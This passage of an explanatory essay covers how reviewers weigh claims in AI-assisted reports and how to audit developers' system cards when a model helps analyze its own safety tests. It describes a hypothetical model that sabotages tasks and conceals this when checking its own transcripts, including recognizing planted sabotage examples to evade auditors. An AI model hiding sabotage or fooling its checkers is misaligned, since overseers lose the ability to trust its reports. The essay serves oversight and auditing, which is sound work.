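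Some uncertainty will remain. In the depot example, a report that the officer checked against her notes had a likelihood ratio of 9.0, which from even odds gives a 90% probability that the claim is true. Whether that is enough depends on what happens if the claim is wrong.

Suppose a new valve test costs $10,000, and accepting a false entry that the valve was tested would cost $200,000 on average in damage and injuries. If the regulator is 90% confident that the entry is true, accepting it has an expected cost of 10% of $200,000, or $20,000, so she should order the test. The two costs are equal at 95% confidence, so she should accept the entry only above that level. Now suppose the same report claims that staff replaced a faded sign, and she is also 90% confident in that claim. A visit to check would cost $500, and wrongly accepting the claim would cost $1,000. The expected cost of accepting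 it is $100, so she should accept it without a visit.

A reviewer may accept some claims in a report and retest others, even though the same person signed them all and the same tool drafted them. A single grade for the whole document would hide that difference. She can also skip much of the procedure for routine reports, where no answer from the signatory would change what she does.

### When AI developers report on their own models

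Companies that build AI systems publish safety reports, often called system cards, on new models, and regulators and customers rely on them. These reports are unusual among AI-assisted documents because the model being assessed may also analyze the results.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it announced that staff had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training and diagnose test results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could influence the systems meant to measure it.

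Suppose a checker reads thousands of test transcripts for signs that a model sabotages its tasks, and finds none. If the model is safe, any competent checker reaches this conclusion 95% of the time. If the model does sabotage tasks, an independent checker misses the evidence 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 4.75. But if the checker is the model itself and it conceals its sabotage, it might report nothing 90% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.06. When a model has checked itself, a regulator who thinks there is an even chance that a sabotaging model would conceal it should divide 0.95 by 0.55, the average of 0.20 and 0.90, for a ratio of about 1.7.

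When a model reviews transcripts of its own tests, its finding is least reliable if the model has hidden goals, which the assessment exists to detect. Ordinary drafting errors don't systematically favor the developer, but errors caused by hidden goals could. Even a model with no hidden goals could miss the same kind of mistake in the transcripts that it made in the tests, because of a blind spot that affects both tasks. Using another model from the same company may not help much, because related models tend to make the same errors.

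A disclosure that staff used the model corresponds to the notice on a Californian police report. It warns the reader without showing what the tool did. To go further, an outside auditor could ask for the equivalent of the other records:

- the raw transcripts, with the instructions that the analyzing model received
- a complete list of test runs, including those that staff stopped or repeated
- the names of the people who read transcripts themselves, and how many they read
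- the first draft of any passage that a model wrote

The list of runs matters because a developer can report ten accurate results and leave out an eleventh. With the list, the auditor can draw runs at random and check whether the published report reflects them, as the regulator did with the pressure tests. She can also have people read a random sample of the transcripts. If 5% of all the transcripts contain troubling behavior that the model's analysis missed, a sample of 59 will probably include at least one of those.

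Auditors can also plant transcripts that contain known sabotage among the real ones and count how many of the planted ones the analyzing model reports. If it reports all 59 planted examples, its miss rate for examples of that kind is probably below 5%. The test covers only behavior that the auditors thought to plant. A model that recognized the planted examples could also report them all and still leave out its own sabotage, so this check can't replace human reading.

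An auditor's power to demand documents or access to a model comes from a contract or from law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks, the Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. An auditor hired by the developer gets only the access the developer agrees to, so the published audit should list what the auditor requested but did not receive.
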